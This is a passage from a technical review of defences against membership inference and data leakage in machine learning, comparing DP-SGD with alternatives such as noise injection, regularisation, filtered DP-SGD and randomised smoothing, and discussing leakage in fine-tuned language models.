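The leakage figures for DP-SGD are doubtful too. The advantage should fall with the privacy budget, but it rises from 0.21 at ε = 8 to 0.27 at ε = 1, where the Gaussian form of the guarantee caps it at about 0.15. The likely explanation is the small number of models, 24 for each DP-SGD setting. The advantage treats an AUC below 0.5 the same as one equally far above it, so even a record that leaks nothing scores above zero by chance. With 12 models that trained on the record and 12 that didn't, chance alone gives an average of about 0.19.

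The same effect could explain the shield's 0.11, since chance alone would give about 0.13 with the main experiment's 48 models. Both methods may therefore hide the exact record almost completely, so the table can't be used to rank them on leakage. It does show that the shield does not reduce accuracy.

The bigger problem is that an attacker could still tell whether an image's near-copies were in the training data when the original was absent, with an advantage of 0.60 averaged over all 48 images. In another test, as the number of copies grew from 1 to 16, the attacker's advantage in detecting the original fell from 0.09 to 0.01, but the advantage in detecting the copies rose from 0.12 to 0.48.

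In the HIV clinic example, an attacker who can detect eight near-copies of the patient's file in the training data learns his diagnosis, even if nobody can tell whether the ninth version was there too.

The shield also protects only the records that receive copies, and the attacker's advantage on 256 other images did not change. Shielding all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take 400,000 extra images. The shield works less well for language models, where an attacker could still detect the exact news article among its near-copies with an AUC of 0.75. Liu and colleagues do not propose it as a privacy defence or a replacement for differential privacy. They warn that anyone who can add data to a training set could use the same method to weaken or fake evidence of membership.

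### Adding noise to the model's answers

DynaNoise, from Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, needs no retraining. It changes the answers of a finished model and adds more noise to confident predictions, because training records tend to produce them. For each query, it computes

R = 1 − H / log k,

where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and k is the number of classes. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class 98% and splits the rest evenly has R = 0.94, and a completely even prediction has R = 0. The noise has variance σ₀²(1 + λR), where σ₀² and λ are settings, and goes into the raw scores behind the probabilities. The software then divides the scores by a "temperature" above 1, which makes all predictions less confident, and converts them back into probabilities.

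On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 78.1%, and the success rate of a LiRA-style attack fell from 61.0% to 53.4%, where 50% is chance. The attack's success rate fell much less on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, from 57.2% to 56.0%. The main comparison covers five other heuristic defences, including HAMP, RelaxLoss and SELENA, but not DP-SGD.

The attacks were too weak to support strong conclusions. Two of them used thresholds fixed in advance, and one of these two answered "member" whenever the top probability exceeded 90%. If a defence keeps all confidences below 90%, this attack always answers "non-member" and is right exactly half the time. In these tests, all six attacks had 50.0% accuracy against HAMP on CIFAR-10, whereas Aerni and colleagues had identified 28.5% of the canaries despite HAMP.

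The LiRA-style attack was also a reduced version. It used five shadow models without the defence and pooled their losses over all records. LiRA is strong because it estimates a normal range for each record, which this version did not do.

An attacker who knows about DynaNoise could do better. They could multiply the logarithm of each published probability by the temperature to recover the noisy scores, apart from a constant, so the temperature step hides nothing from them. In the tests of DynaNoise's settings, raising the temperature lowered attack success more than adding noise did, so much of the measured protection may be reversible. The attacker could also send the same query many times and average out the noise. Forough and Haddadi's threat model excludes repeated queries and attacks that use only the predicted class.

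Their summary score subtracts the loss in accuracy from the average drop in attack success across six attacks. A defence can therefore raise its score by stopping weak attacks, although a real attacker would use the strongest one.

### Ordinary regularisation

Several techniques that developers already use against overfitting also reduce leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) compared some of them with DP-SGD. The best one combined a penalty on large parameters with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Advantage here means the largest difference between an attack's TPR and FPR at any threshold.

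| Training | Shopping records: accuracy | Advantage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 13.9% | 87.9% | 22.1% |
| Light penalty, 25% dropout | 87.1% | 3.7% | 91.8% | 15.4% |
| Light penalty, 50% dropout | 84.5% | 2.5% | 84.9% | 7.5% |
| Strong penalty, no dropout | 76.2% | 1.7% | 59.7% | 0.8% |
| DP-SGD (ε = 2.38 and 4.95) | 61.2% | 0.7% | 59.6% | 0.5% |

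On shopping records, light dropout kept the attacker's advantage within three points of DP-SGD's and was 26 points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy by almost four points but left most of the leakage. Label smoothing, another common technique, made the CIFAR-10 model leak much more, raising the attacker's advantage to 37.0%.

The strong penalty and DP-SGD had almost the same accuracy and leakage on CIFAR-10. This suggests that much of DP-SGD's protection in the table comes from the model having learned little, which can happen with any method. The DP-SGD baseline is again weak, since De and colleagues had already reached 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Both budgets are also too small to show how well DP-SGD can protect data at high accuracy.

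Khalil and colleagues ran only two simple attacks, which apply one threshold to every record's loss or entropy. They did not run an adaptive attack or measure the worst case, and they leave the TPR at low FPRs to future work. These gaps matter because, in their own analysis, the records that still leaked from the best CIFAR-10 model were mostly outliers, such as a cat behind a red net. The average advantage on shopping records was 3.7%, but a few people could still be fully exposed.

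They also propose a fix for such records, which blends a record's scores with those of the typical example of its predicted class when the record lies far from that example. This cut the advantage on the best CIFAR-10 model from 15.4% to 7.7% without changing accuracy. But like HAMP's output step, it changes only the answers and leaves the memorised information in the model.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of regularisation, concluding that LiRA's advantage largely disappears when developers use standard techniques against overfitting or start from a pretrained network, with no loss of model accuracy. It also notes that members are usually rare among the people an attacker might test, which makes accusations less reliable.

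Accusations of membership are much less reliable when few of the candidates are members. Against the undefended network of Aerni and colleagues, LiRA had a TPR of 13.4% at an FPR of 0.1% on ordinary images. At those rates, 99% of its accusations are correct if half of the candidates are members, but only 58% are correct if one in a hundred is. For the mislabelled canaries, which the attack always found, 91% are still correct when one in a hundred candidates is a member.

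Rarity therefore protects ordinary records much better than exposed ones. Good generalisation isn't enough to protect the exposed ones either, since the attack found every canary even though that undefended network was 94.1% accurate on new images. Light dropout and a light penalty are sensible defaults because they can improve both accuracy and privacy, but none of these studies has shown that they protect the most exposed records as well as DP-SGD does.

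### Protecting predictions instead of training

Robust Privacy, from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, acts when someone uses the model. For each query, the software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Researchers developed this technique, called randomised smoothing, to stop attackers from changing a model's answer with tiny changes to the input. If the most common class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer provably stays the same for every input within a distance of

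R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Anyone who learns only the answer therefore cannot tell the true input from any other input within that distance, apart from a small chance that the estimate of R is wrong.

This helps against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a typical example of a class. Jin and colleagues tested it on a classifier that recognises 1,000 celebrities. The attacker starts with an artificial face, makes small changes to it, and uses the resulting changes in the predicted name to move towards a face that the model firmly assigns to the target person. The attack succeeds if a separate classifier recognises the target in the final image.

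| Protection | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomly changing 5% of the answers | 95.4% | 71% |

Unlike the other studies, this one ran DP-SGD at very large budgets, from 3.25 million to 115 million, so one version was nearly as accurate as the model protected by smoothing. However, the researchers did little tuning, trying five noise levels but only one batch size, clipping threshold and learning rate. They also ran the inversion attack with its recommended settings, without adapting it to the defence. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could try changes to the face beyond the distance within which the answer stays fixed.

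The proven part of the protection is small for images. With σ = 0.05 and a 90% majority against 10% for the runner-up, R is about 0.064. Spread evenly over the 12,288 numbers in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, that is a change of about 0.0006 in each. The formal guarantee therefore covers only images that look identical to the original. The fall in attack success from 73% to 21% is an experimental result.

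These results are weak evidence about which method better protects training records. Inversion recovers what a model has learned about a class, and a model can learn a person's general appearance from many photographs without depending on any one of them. DP-SGD limits the influence of each photograph, so it reduces this leak only indirectly. Robust Privacy does not change the model's parameters, so an attacker who obtains the model file can skip the smoothing. Jin and colleagues did not test membership inference.

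They also tested a leak in which an observer infers something private about a user from the model's prediction about them. DP-SGD doesn't address this leak, because the user may not appear in the training data. In a test on insurance records, the observer knew everything about a person except their age. Smoothing widened the typical range of ages consistent with the prediction from 23.5 to 27.7 years, and accuracy fell from 100% to 92.9%.

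The two methods can therefore work together. A hospital could train with DP-SGD to limit what the model retains about each patient, then use smoothing to limit what each answer reveals. Jin and colleagues recommend treating the methods as complementary but did not test the combination. It would require extra computation, because their best results needed 100 noisy copies of every query in the face test and 5,000 in the insurance test. The combination would not stop someone from copying the model. In their tests, an attacker could still train an imitation on the protected model's answers, and the imitation became less accurate only as the protected model did.

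### The high-accuracy baseline is still missing

None of these studies compared a new defence with Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD networks, which reached 88% and 91% accuracy. Rita and colleagues reused that set-up, but the only rival defence they included was RelaxLoss, from 2022.

The missing test would not take much compute by the standards of this field. A researcher with a new defence could train 64 models, attack 500 mislabelled images and compare the result with the published figure of 2.7% at 88.3% accuracy. To test the shield, the researcher would also need to check whether an attacker can detect the near-copies.

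The table lists each method's own figures. The leakage measures differ between rows, so each figure can be compared only with the DP-SGD result in the same row. The last row gives the 2024 result for reference.

| Defence | Threat tested | Accuracy | Leakage | Quality of DP-SGD baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAST | Membership, mainly through the loss | 67.4% | AUC 0.535 (DP-SGD 0.512) | Weak: budgets up to 300, accuracy not matched | Cheap, but leaks more than DP-SGD |
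| Near-copy shield | Membership of the exact record | 90% | Advantage 0.11 (DP-SGD 0.21 to 0.31) | Weak: 57% to 68% accuracy | Near-copies stay detectable, so little real privacy |
| DynaNoise | Membership through confidence scores | 78.1% | LiRA-style attack right 53.4% of the time | No DP-SGD in the main comparison | Unproven against adaptive attacks |
| Light penalty and 25% dropout | Membership, average over records | 87.1% (shopping), 91.8% (CIFAR-10) | Advantage 3.7% and 15.4% (DP-SGD 0.7% and 0.5%) | Weak: budgets below 5, about 60% accuracy | Good default, worst case unknown |
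| Robust Privacy | Model inversion | 98.4% | Attack success 21% (DP-SGD 44%) | Fair: similar accuracy, little tuning | Complements DP-SGD |
| DP-SGD, ε of about 3,600 | Membership of mislabelled canaries | 88.3% | TPR 2.7% at 0.1% FPR | Not applicable | Reference point for future tests |

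## Can DP-SGD be changed to leak less at the same budget or accuracy?

DP-SGD can probably be changed to leak less, but the evidence so far comes from budgets of about 10 or less, where networks are much less accurate than the 88% that Aerni and colleagues required. The most promising change is filtered DP-SGD, which drops the records that stand out most during training. In most audits it lowered the measured leakage, reduced accuracy by about one point and left the formal budget unchanged. Other proposals change how developers choose the noise, how the noise at different steps is related, or which layers get the most protection, but the evidence that these reduce leakage is much weaker.

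### Dropping the records that stand out

Mislabelled images and other unusual records tend to produce large gradients. Modi and colleagues use this to find and remove such records before the model memorises them. Their filter works alongside ordinary DP-SGD:

1. Train for one pass over the data, and score each record when it enters a batch. The default score is the size of the largest single entry in the record's gradient.
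2. After the pass, rank the records within each class and drop the highest scorers. The image tests dropped five per class.
3. Keep training. A dropped record never returns, and its gradient counts as zero from then on.
4. Repeat after every pass.

Over 100 passes, the filter removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images (10% of the training set), 8.3% of MNIST and 6.5% of a set of shopping records. Ranking within each class keeps the filter from mostly removing records from harder-to-learn classes.

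The empirical epsilon depends on the choice of score. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, it fell to 0 with the default score and with one that measures how concentrated a gradient is in a few large entries. It stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 with most of the others, including the gradient's overall length.

### Why the formal budget does not change

A filter that uses private data could easily break the privacy guarantee. Modi and colleagues avoid this by scoring each record using only the record itself and the model that DP-SGD has trained so far.

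Suppose four patients in a class have scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the filter drops one record, removing the patient with 9 and keeping the other three. If a fifth patient with a score of 10 joins the class, the filter removes the new patient instead and keeps 9, 7, 4 and 2. The two filtered datasets still differ by one record, which is now that of the patient with 9. The next step of DP-SGD hides a difference of one record, whoever it belongs to, so it uses the same amount of the privacy budget as before.

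The proof shows that whenever two datasets differ by one record and the filter drops the k highest-scoring records from each, the remaining datasets differ by at most one record. The privacy accountant can therefore add up the steps as usual.

This argument fails if one record can change the scores of the others. Older filters against poisoned data compare each record with statistics of the whole dataset, such as the average gradient, so adding one patient would shift everybody's score and the two filtered datasets could differ in many places. Those filters also need about 1% of the data to be poisoned to work, whereas an auditor may plant a single canary.

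The guarantee covers the models but not the list of dropped records, so a developer should keep that list secret. The training method must also treat records the same way regardless of their order.

### What the audits found

Each audit in the table covers 400 models at a proven ε of 10. ClipBKD is the canary built along the direction in which the training data varies least.

| Data and canary | Empirical ε, DP-SGD | Empirical ε, filtered | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, filtered |
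|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| MNIST, mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.9% |

Training can leak information even when the empirical epsilon is 0. If an audit used 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it, an attack could flag 55% of the first group and 45% of the second, and the empirical epsilon would still be 0.

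These figures also use both audit shortcuts that can inflate the empirical epsilon. Without them, the unfiltered figure for ClipBKD on CIFAR-10 is 0.25 instead of 2.93, and the figure for the mislabelled image is 0, so the filter has little left to reduce. The strongest evidence for the filter comes from 1,000 MNIST models with a blank image as the canary, where it lowered the empirical epsilon from 4.01 to 0.09 with the shortcuts and from 0.89 to 0 without them.

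Small differences between audits are mostly noise. In three separate experiments, Modi and colleagues audited the same small CIFAR-10 network with the same filter and a blank canary, and got 0, 0.36 and 0.43. One unfiltered audit gave 0.46.

Modi and colleagues audited 25 combinations of dataset, network and budget with a single simple canary, and leakage appeared to rise in three: MNIST and a larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2, and the shopping records at ε = 6. They attribute the rises to chance, which is plausible because the values were small or the confidence intervals overlapped. The filter reduced accuracy most on the shopping records at ε = 10, from 87.7% to 83.1%. In the other 24 combinations, the loss was at most 1.5 points.

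The filter also worked less well against many canaries at once. When Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, the filter removed about three quarters of them. The empirical epsilon for detecting the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67, and it rose slightly under one of the stricter calculations.

Modi and colleagues also tried the filter without DP-SGD noise, against the label-only attack that had identified 28.5% of the canaries despite HAMP. With 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models, the attack's TPR was 0.95% at an FPR of 0.1%. That is lower than the 2.7% for the DP-SGD network with 88% accuracy, but the two figures are not comparable. Unlike HAMP, the filter leaves the model's confidence visible, so LiRA would have been the more natural test. They also give no accuracy for this model.

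The larger gap in the evidence concerns accuracy. The filtered CIFAR-10 networks reached about 71% accuracy, while De and colleagues reached 81.4% at a smaller budget. Modi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to limited computing power, which forced them to use smaller batches and no altered copies of the images in most tests. Nobody has tested the filter on a network with 88% accuracy and a budget in the thousands.

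Filtering might help more there, since such a network memorises more. It might also reduce accuracy more, because the filter removes the kind of rare example that, according to Feldman's theory, an accurate model needs to memorise. A network with 71% accuracy has probably not learned most of those examples, so removing them barely lowers its accuracy.

### Attacks aimed at the filter

An attacker who knows about the filter could look for a canary that the model memorises but the filter does not remove. Modi and colleagues searched for one by starting with an MNIST image of a 1 labelled as 0. They repeatedly altered it to fit the wrong label better and to keep its gradient below the cut-off for removal.

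At best, the search delayed the canary's removal from about the sixth of 100 passes to the seventeenth. It also weakened the canary, whose empirical epsilon without the filter was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original image. With the filter, it was 0. The search was fairly small, with one starting image and 50 rounds of changes, so a better canary may exist.

Attackers who can write gradients directly do much better. In one attack, Modi and colleagues planted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to escape removal by the filter. The group's empirical epsilon was 27.26 with or without the filter.

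Another attack used the filter to increase the leak. It planted 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. Without the filter, the two groups cancelled out and the empirical epsilon was 4.43. The filter removed the larger gradients, so nothing cancelled the smaller ones and the empirical epsilon rose to 27.26. Neither result contradicts the proven budget of 10, which covers one record, not a group of hundreds.

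Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the cancelling attack by planting inputs instead of gradients, because they couldn't control the size of the gradients throughout training. A developer who computes all the gradients and publishes only the final model is therefore fairly safe from it. The attack is a more realistic risk in federated learning, where participants may compute their own gradients.

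### What filtering means for unusual people

The records the filter drops often belong to people who differ from the majority. Modi and colleagues tested this with MNIST digits split into even and odd classes. Most even digits were red and most odd digits were blue, but a minority in each class had the other colour.

| Minority's share of its class | Minority images dropped | Majority images dropped |
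|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| 5% | 21% to 28% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| 10% | 9% to 12% | 0.5% to 0.8% |
| 25% | 3% to 4% | 0.8% to 1.1% |

The filter dropped less than 2% of each class but removed every member of the smallest minority. The model's accuracy on the minority groups also fell.

In a hospital, the dropped records could be those of patients with a rare disease, or of an ethnic group that the hospital seldom treats. The model then reveals less about those patients, but it also learns less about people like them. Modi and colleagues reply that any method with low measured leakage has to limit what the model memorises about such records. An audit without the filter supports this: the empirical epsilon was 1.15 for a minority canary and 0.04 for a majority one. But limiting a record's influence is different from dropping the record, and a developer should check accuracy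 for each group before using the filter.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues reported in 2022 that removing the most vulnerable records can make others more vulnerable, which they called the privacy onion effect. Modi and colleagues looked for this effect with 1,000 MNIST models and found no leakage comparable to that of the original canary.

The models in that test differed only in whether they had trained on the canary. The test can therefore show whether the loss on another record reveals the canary's presence, but not whether an attacker could tell that the other record was in the training data. Testing that would require models trained with and without the records just below the cut-off.

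### Setting the noise by attack risk

Developers usually choose ε and then search for the noise multiplier that achieves it. They could instead decide how often an attacker may be right and calculate the noise from that. Cherubin and colleagues' limits allow a version of this, but these limits are approximate. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) gives a formula that holds exactly as an upper limit.

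It applies to DP-SGD with random allocation, where each record enters exactly one randomly chosen step in every pass over the data. With M steps per pass, E passes and noise multiplier σ, the accuracy of any membership inference attack on any one record is at most

1/2 + 1/4 × √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

The attacker is assumed to start with even odds, so 50% means the model reveals nothing. The formula divides by M because the attacker doesn't know which of the M steps in a pass used the record. Each further pass gives the attacker another chance, hence the power E.

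Suppose that a developer plans 10 passes of 100 steps and wants to hold every attacker to 55%:

1. The square root may be at most 0.2, so the expression raised to the power 10 may be at most 1.04.
2. The tenth root of 1.04 is 1.00393, so (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/100 may be at most 0.00393.
3. Therefore e^(1/σ²) may be at most 1.393, and 1/σ² at most 0.3315.
4. The smallest allowed σ is 1.737.

A computer does this in about a microsecond. With one recent accountant for random allocation, a single check of a given σ took between 6.5 minutes and 7.1 hours, and a search needs several such checks.

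Ertan and van Dijk trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with these settings, one with a cat image mislabelled as a deer and one without that image. Their attack was right 51.3% of the time over 150 pairs. On a simple linear model, where they could calculate the best possible attack, that attack was right 53.3% of the time, against the same limit of 55%. The limit is therefore close to what an ideal attacker can achieve, although attacks on real networks fall well short of it.

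The formula gives somewhat more noise than necessary. Ertan and van Dijk also compute the exact minimum, which takes about ten seconds and is 13% to 20% lower. Using it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point.

A privacy target stated as attack accuracy is easier to explain to a hospital than ε, but it does not reduce the loss in model accuracy. For a target of 55%, the exact minimum noise corresponds to an ε of about 1, and the CIFAR-10 networks were only about 41% accurate.

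The formula also doesn't help a developer who wants high accuracy. With the 88% network's batch size and number of passes, limiting attackers to 55% would require a σ of about 14.6, more than 70 times the noise that network used.

A cap on accuracy also only loosely limits the attacks that matter most, those with few false positives. A 55% cap alone allows a TPR of up to 10.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. The noise limits such attacks much more tightly, but the developer needs ε or the Gaussian μ to show it. Ertan and van Dijk acknowledge that their result does not fully describe attacks at low false positive rates.

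### Noise that partly cancels itself

DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, and the final model contains the sum of that noise. Matrix mechanisms correlate the noise between steps, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. They are named after the matrix that sets how much of each earlier draw to subtract at each step.

If each step adds fresh noise and subtracts half of the previous step's fresh noise, about half of each draw cancels in the running total, so the accumulated noise is about half as large. However, an attacker who sees every step can combine steps to remove some of the noise. If each record is used only once, the developer needs about 15% more noise per step to keep the same ε. The final model still contains about 42% less noise than it would with independent noise at each step.

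Cancelling all the earlier noise would gain nothing, because a record used early would affect every later total, and an attacker could average those totals to expose it. Designers of matrix mechanisms therefore look for the pattern between no cancellation and full cancellation that improves accuracy most.

*Benchmarking Differential Privacy Optimizers* (Zaki, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, compared these methods with DP-SGD in 2,476 training runs. It also covered three methods that keep independent noise. DP-AdamBC corrects an error that the noise introduces into the Adam optimiser, DP-Dice feeds back part of what clipping removed, and DP-DiSK filters the noisy gradients to estimate the true ones.

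None of those three beat DP-SGD overall. Matrix mechanisms beat it when the privacy budget was relaxed. Under strict budgets, only one matrix variant, which accounts for how training converges, consistently beat DP-SGD, and it did so when training took several passes over the data. This pattern makes sense because DP-SGD benefits from random sampling, which reduces privacy loss most when each step is already very private. Matrix mechanisms don't need random sampling, so they also suit federated learning, where sampling people at random is often impractical.

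Zaki measured accuracy at a fixed budget and did not attack the models. A developer could turn higher accuracy into better privacy by choosing a smaller budget, but at an equal ε a matrix mechanism might leak more than DP-SGD. The accumulated noise in the final model helps hide a record. In the example above, a record used once would stand out about 1.7 times as clearly against the noise under the matrix mechanism as under DP-SGD with the same budget and no sampling.

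Audits could test this, but Modi and colleagues note that little work exists on how best to audit private training methods other than DP-SGD. Their filter doesn't yet cover one prominent alternative, DP-FTRL, because the noise in DP-FTRL depends on the order of the records.

### Protecting the layers that leak most

Some services return the numbers that a network's inner layers compute, called intermediate representations, for other software to use in search or classification. Deeper layers tend to reveal more about membership than shallow ones, but DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to all of them. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that protects the leakiest layers more.

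One approach is to first train a network on public data and attack each of its layers to estimate how much that layer leaks. During private training, the part of each gradient that belongs to the risky layers is shrunk and the rest is enlarged, so that the gradient's total length stays the same. The noise has the same scale in every layer, so it then hides more of the signal in the risky ones.

The table gives the attack's accuracy on the most exposed layer, where 50% is chance.

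| Data | Budget ε | DP-SGD | Layer-wise version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| CelebA | 8 | 68.5% | 65.6% |

The gains were 1.7 to 2.9 points, and test accuracy stayed within two points of the best competing method. The shallow layers became easier to attack. On CelebA, for example, the attack's accuracy on the first layer rose from 57.1% to 60.6%.

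The attack accuracies look too high to take at face value. At ε = 5, the Gaussian form of the guarantee limits any attack on any single record to about 71% accuracy, and attacks on ordinary images should fall far below that worst-case limit. But the attack on MNIST reached about 71%, and it reached 71.8% against another DP-SGD variant in the comparison. The accuracies may include records that the attacker had trained on, which is how Meng and colleagues calculated their risk estimates for the layers.

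More seriously, the privacy proof does not support the claimed ε. The method computes the layer weights from the current batch's gradients before adding noise, and Meng and colleagues assume this uses no privacy budget because each record's reweighted gradient still has a length of at most C. But the weights apply to the whole batch, so adding one record can change every other record's contribution. The weights also depend on gradient lengths before clipping, so nothing limits how far one extreme record can shift them. The sum can therefore change by much more than C, which makes the noise too small.

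A developer could fix this by calculating the weights from public data or earlier noisy updates, but that might change the results. The published comparison therefore does not establish that the method leaks less at the same budget.

### How well published improvements hold up

Researchers have published many other changes to DP-SGD, most of which aim for higher accuracy at the same ε. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) tested 11 whose developers claimed the best results to date. These included new network designs, clipping rules and ways to fine-tune a pretrained model.

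Replications in the original settings gave results consistent with all 11 papers. With a different dataset or network, only 7 of the 11 methods gave the full improvement. Common weaknesses among the other four papers were narrow tests, results from a single training run, and no experiments showing which part of a method produced the gain.

Comparing methods on single runs is especially risky with DP-SGD because its noise makes results vary more, so a lucky run can look like a better method. Bao and Bindschaedler trained networks from 500 random starting points. In one comparison, the best and worst runs differed by 5.57 points with DP-SGD and by 3.61 points without privacy. Results also depend on the software, and two implementations of De and colleagues' method typically differ by one or two points.

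Bao and Bindschaedler recommend running the new method and the baseline under matching conditions, then testing whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, a reliable comparison needs about 16/d² pairs of runs, where d is the average improvement divided by the typical spread between runs. An improvement as large as the spread needs about 16 pairs, and an improvement half that size needs about 64. Meng and colleagues argue that their method preserves accuracy by pointing to a two-point margin between smoothed accuracy curves, which is weak evidence by this standard.

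A method that is more accurate at the same ε may not leak the same amount. Hu and colleagues, cited by Bao and Bindschaedler, found that models with identical formal guarantees can leak very different amounts depending on their training settings. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce leakage without a new algorithm by training several versions to the same accuracy, attacking each one, and keeping the one that leaks least, although a strict accounting would include the privacy budget used by that tuning.

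## Do the findings hold for language models and image generators?

The findings hold only in part, and few tests have used the very large budgets at which DP-SGD did best on CIFAR-10. At budgets of 16 or less, DP-SGD blocked extraction in most language-model tests and reduced attacks on one image generator to chance. But two language models with the same budget can leak very different amounts. In one language-model test that used a huge budget and matched the quality of ordinary training, DP-SGD hid most kinds of planted text but not the kind that is easiest to detect.

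### What changes with text

To train a language model on private data, developers usually start from a model pretrained on public text and fine-tune it on a smaller private set, such as a company's emails. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained model and trains a small set of added parameters, an adapter. DP-SGD then clips only the adapter's gradients and adds noise to them. The privacy guarantee covers the private fine-tuning data but not the pretraining text.

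A language model can also leak training data more directly than a classifier. Anyone who types the words that preceded a phone number in a training email may get the number in reply. Researchers therefore measure extraction, in which the attacker recovers the secret itself, as well as membership inference.

A record is also harder to define in text. The privacy budget may cover one email, a fixed-length sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), or everything one person wrote. *PrivCode* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, protects individual code snippets and treats their accompanying prompts as public.

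The choice matters because the same secret often appears in many records. An employee's phone number may appear at the bottom of hundreds of emails, and a per-email budget covers only one of them. In the Gaussian description of the guarantee, the μ for a group of records is the μ for one record times the number of records. At ε = 2, μ is 0.50, which caps an attack's TPR at 0.48% for an FPR of 0.1%. Ten emails with the same phone number have a joint μ of 5.0, which raises the cap to 97%.

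A developer can instead treat all of a person's emails as one record and clip their combined gradient. This usually reduces accuracy, because there are fewer people than emails, so each record is a larger share of the data. It also doesn't cover copies of the phone number in colleagues' emails.

### Same budget, different leakage

Developers usually pick a budget and then tune the other training settings for accuracy. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained with the same budget leak the same amount. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and two sizes of Llama 2 on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles. They used budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per record.

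Within each budget, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and calculated the noise each combination needed. This gave 15 or 23 combinations for the GPT-2 models and 60 for each Llama setting. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained one, so failed training cannot explain low leakage.

For the emails, one measure was the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce a secret, such as a phone number, relative to the length of the secret. For the author profiles, it was the number of correct answers the model gave when asked which genre an author writes in.

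At ε = 8, one version of the smaller Llama model gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while another did so for almost none. The spread between versions grew with the budget, the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the number of paraphrases of each secret. Retraining with a different random seed mattered much less than changing the settings. The spread also remained when measured on the most exposed secret instead of the average.

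Repetition probably explains why so much leakage was possible at ε = 8. The Llama result comes from a version of TOFU that paraphrases expanded to four times its original size. If four records give the same author's genre, the simplest rule for groups of records gives them a combined ε of 32. Repetition does not explain the differences between settings, since every model trained on the same data.

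The learning rate had the largest effect on leakage, followed by the number of steps and then the batch size. Their coefficients were 0.51, 0.37 and 0.13 in a regression on the GPT-2 results at ε = 4, and the order was the same for Llama at ε = 16. The learning rate is not used to calculate ε, so a developer can raise it without changing the reported budget.

The linear model of training that partly explained the CIFAR-10 results does not predict this. In that model, the learning rate scales the record's influence and the noise equally, so it does not affect leakage. The model also predicts slightly less leakage from small batches and many steps at a given ε, whereas Hu and colleagues found less leakage from large batches and few steps when total computation was fixed. The linear model must leave out something that affects leakage in real fine-tuning.

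The usual advice for improving accuracy at a fixed ε is to use larger batches, a higher learning rate and more steps. Each of these also increased leakage, so part of the accuracy that developers gain by tuning comes at the cost of privacy that ε does not measure. Hu and colleagues propose three rules for predicting which of two models with the same ε leaks less:

1. If one model used no more of anything (batch size, steps and learning rate) and less of at least one, choose it.
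2. If the learning rate and the product of batch size and steps are the same, choose the larger batch.
3. If the product of all three settings is the same, choose the lower learning rate.

To choose from many candidates without running any attacks, a developer sets a minimum accuracy, discards models using the third rule, then the second, then the first, and takes the least accurate model that remains. This procedure came much closer to the least leaky candidate than choosing the most accurate model did, and it beat taking the least accurate model that met the minimum. The rules also worked at budgets other than the two used to derive them, but nobody has tested them above ε = 16.

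The spread is a problem for regulators too. If an agency attacks one model with ε = 8, finds little leakage and approves every model with a budget of 8 or less, it could approve models that leak far more than the one it tested, even some with a somewhat smaller budget.

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller that adjusts the clipping and noise during fine-tuning. They report better language modelling than seven baselines, with membership and canary attacks no more successful than against those baselines. However, the controller uses gradient sizes and losses from before the noise is added, and the accounting they describe covers only the noisy updates, so the true privacy budget may be larger than the one they report.

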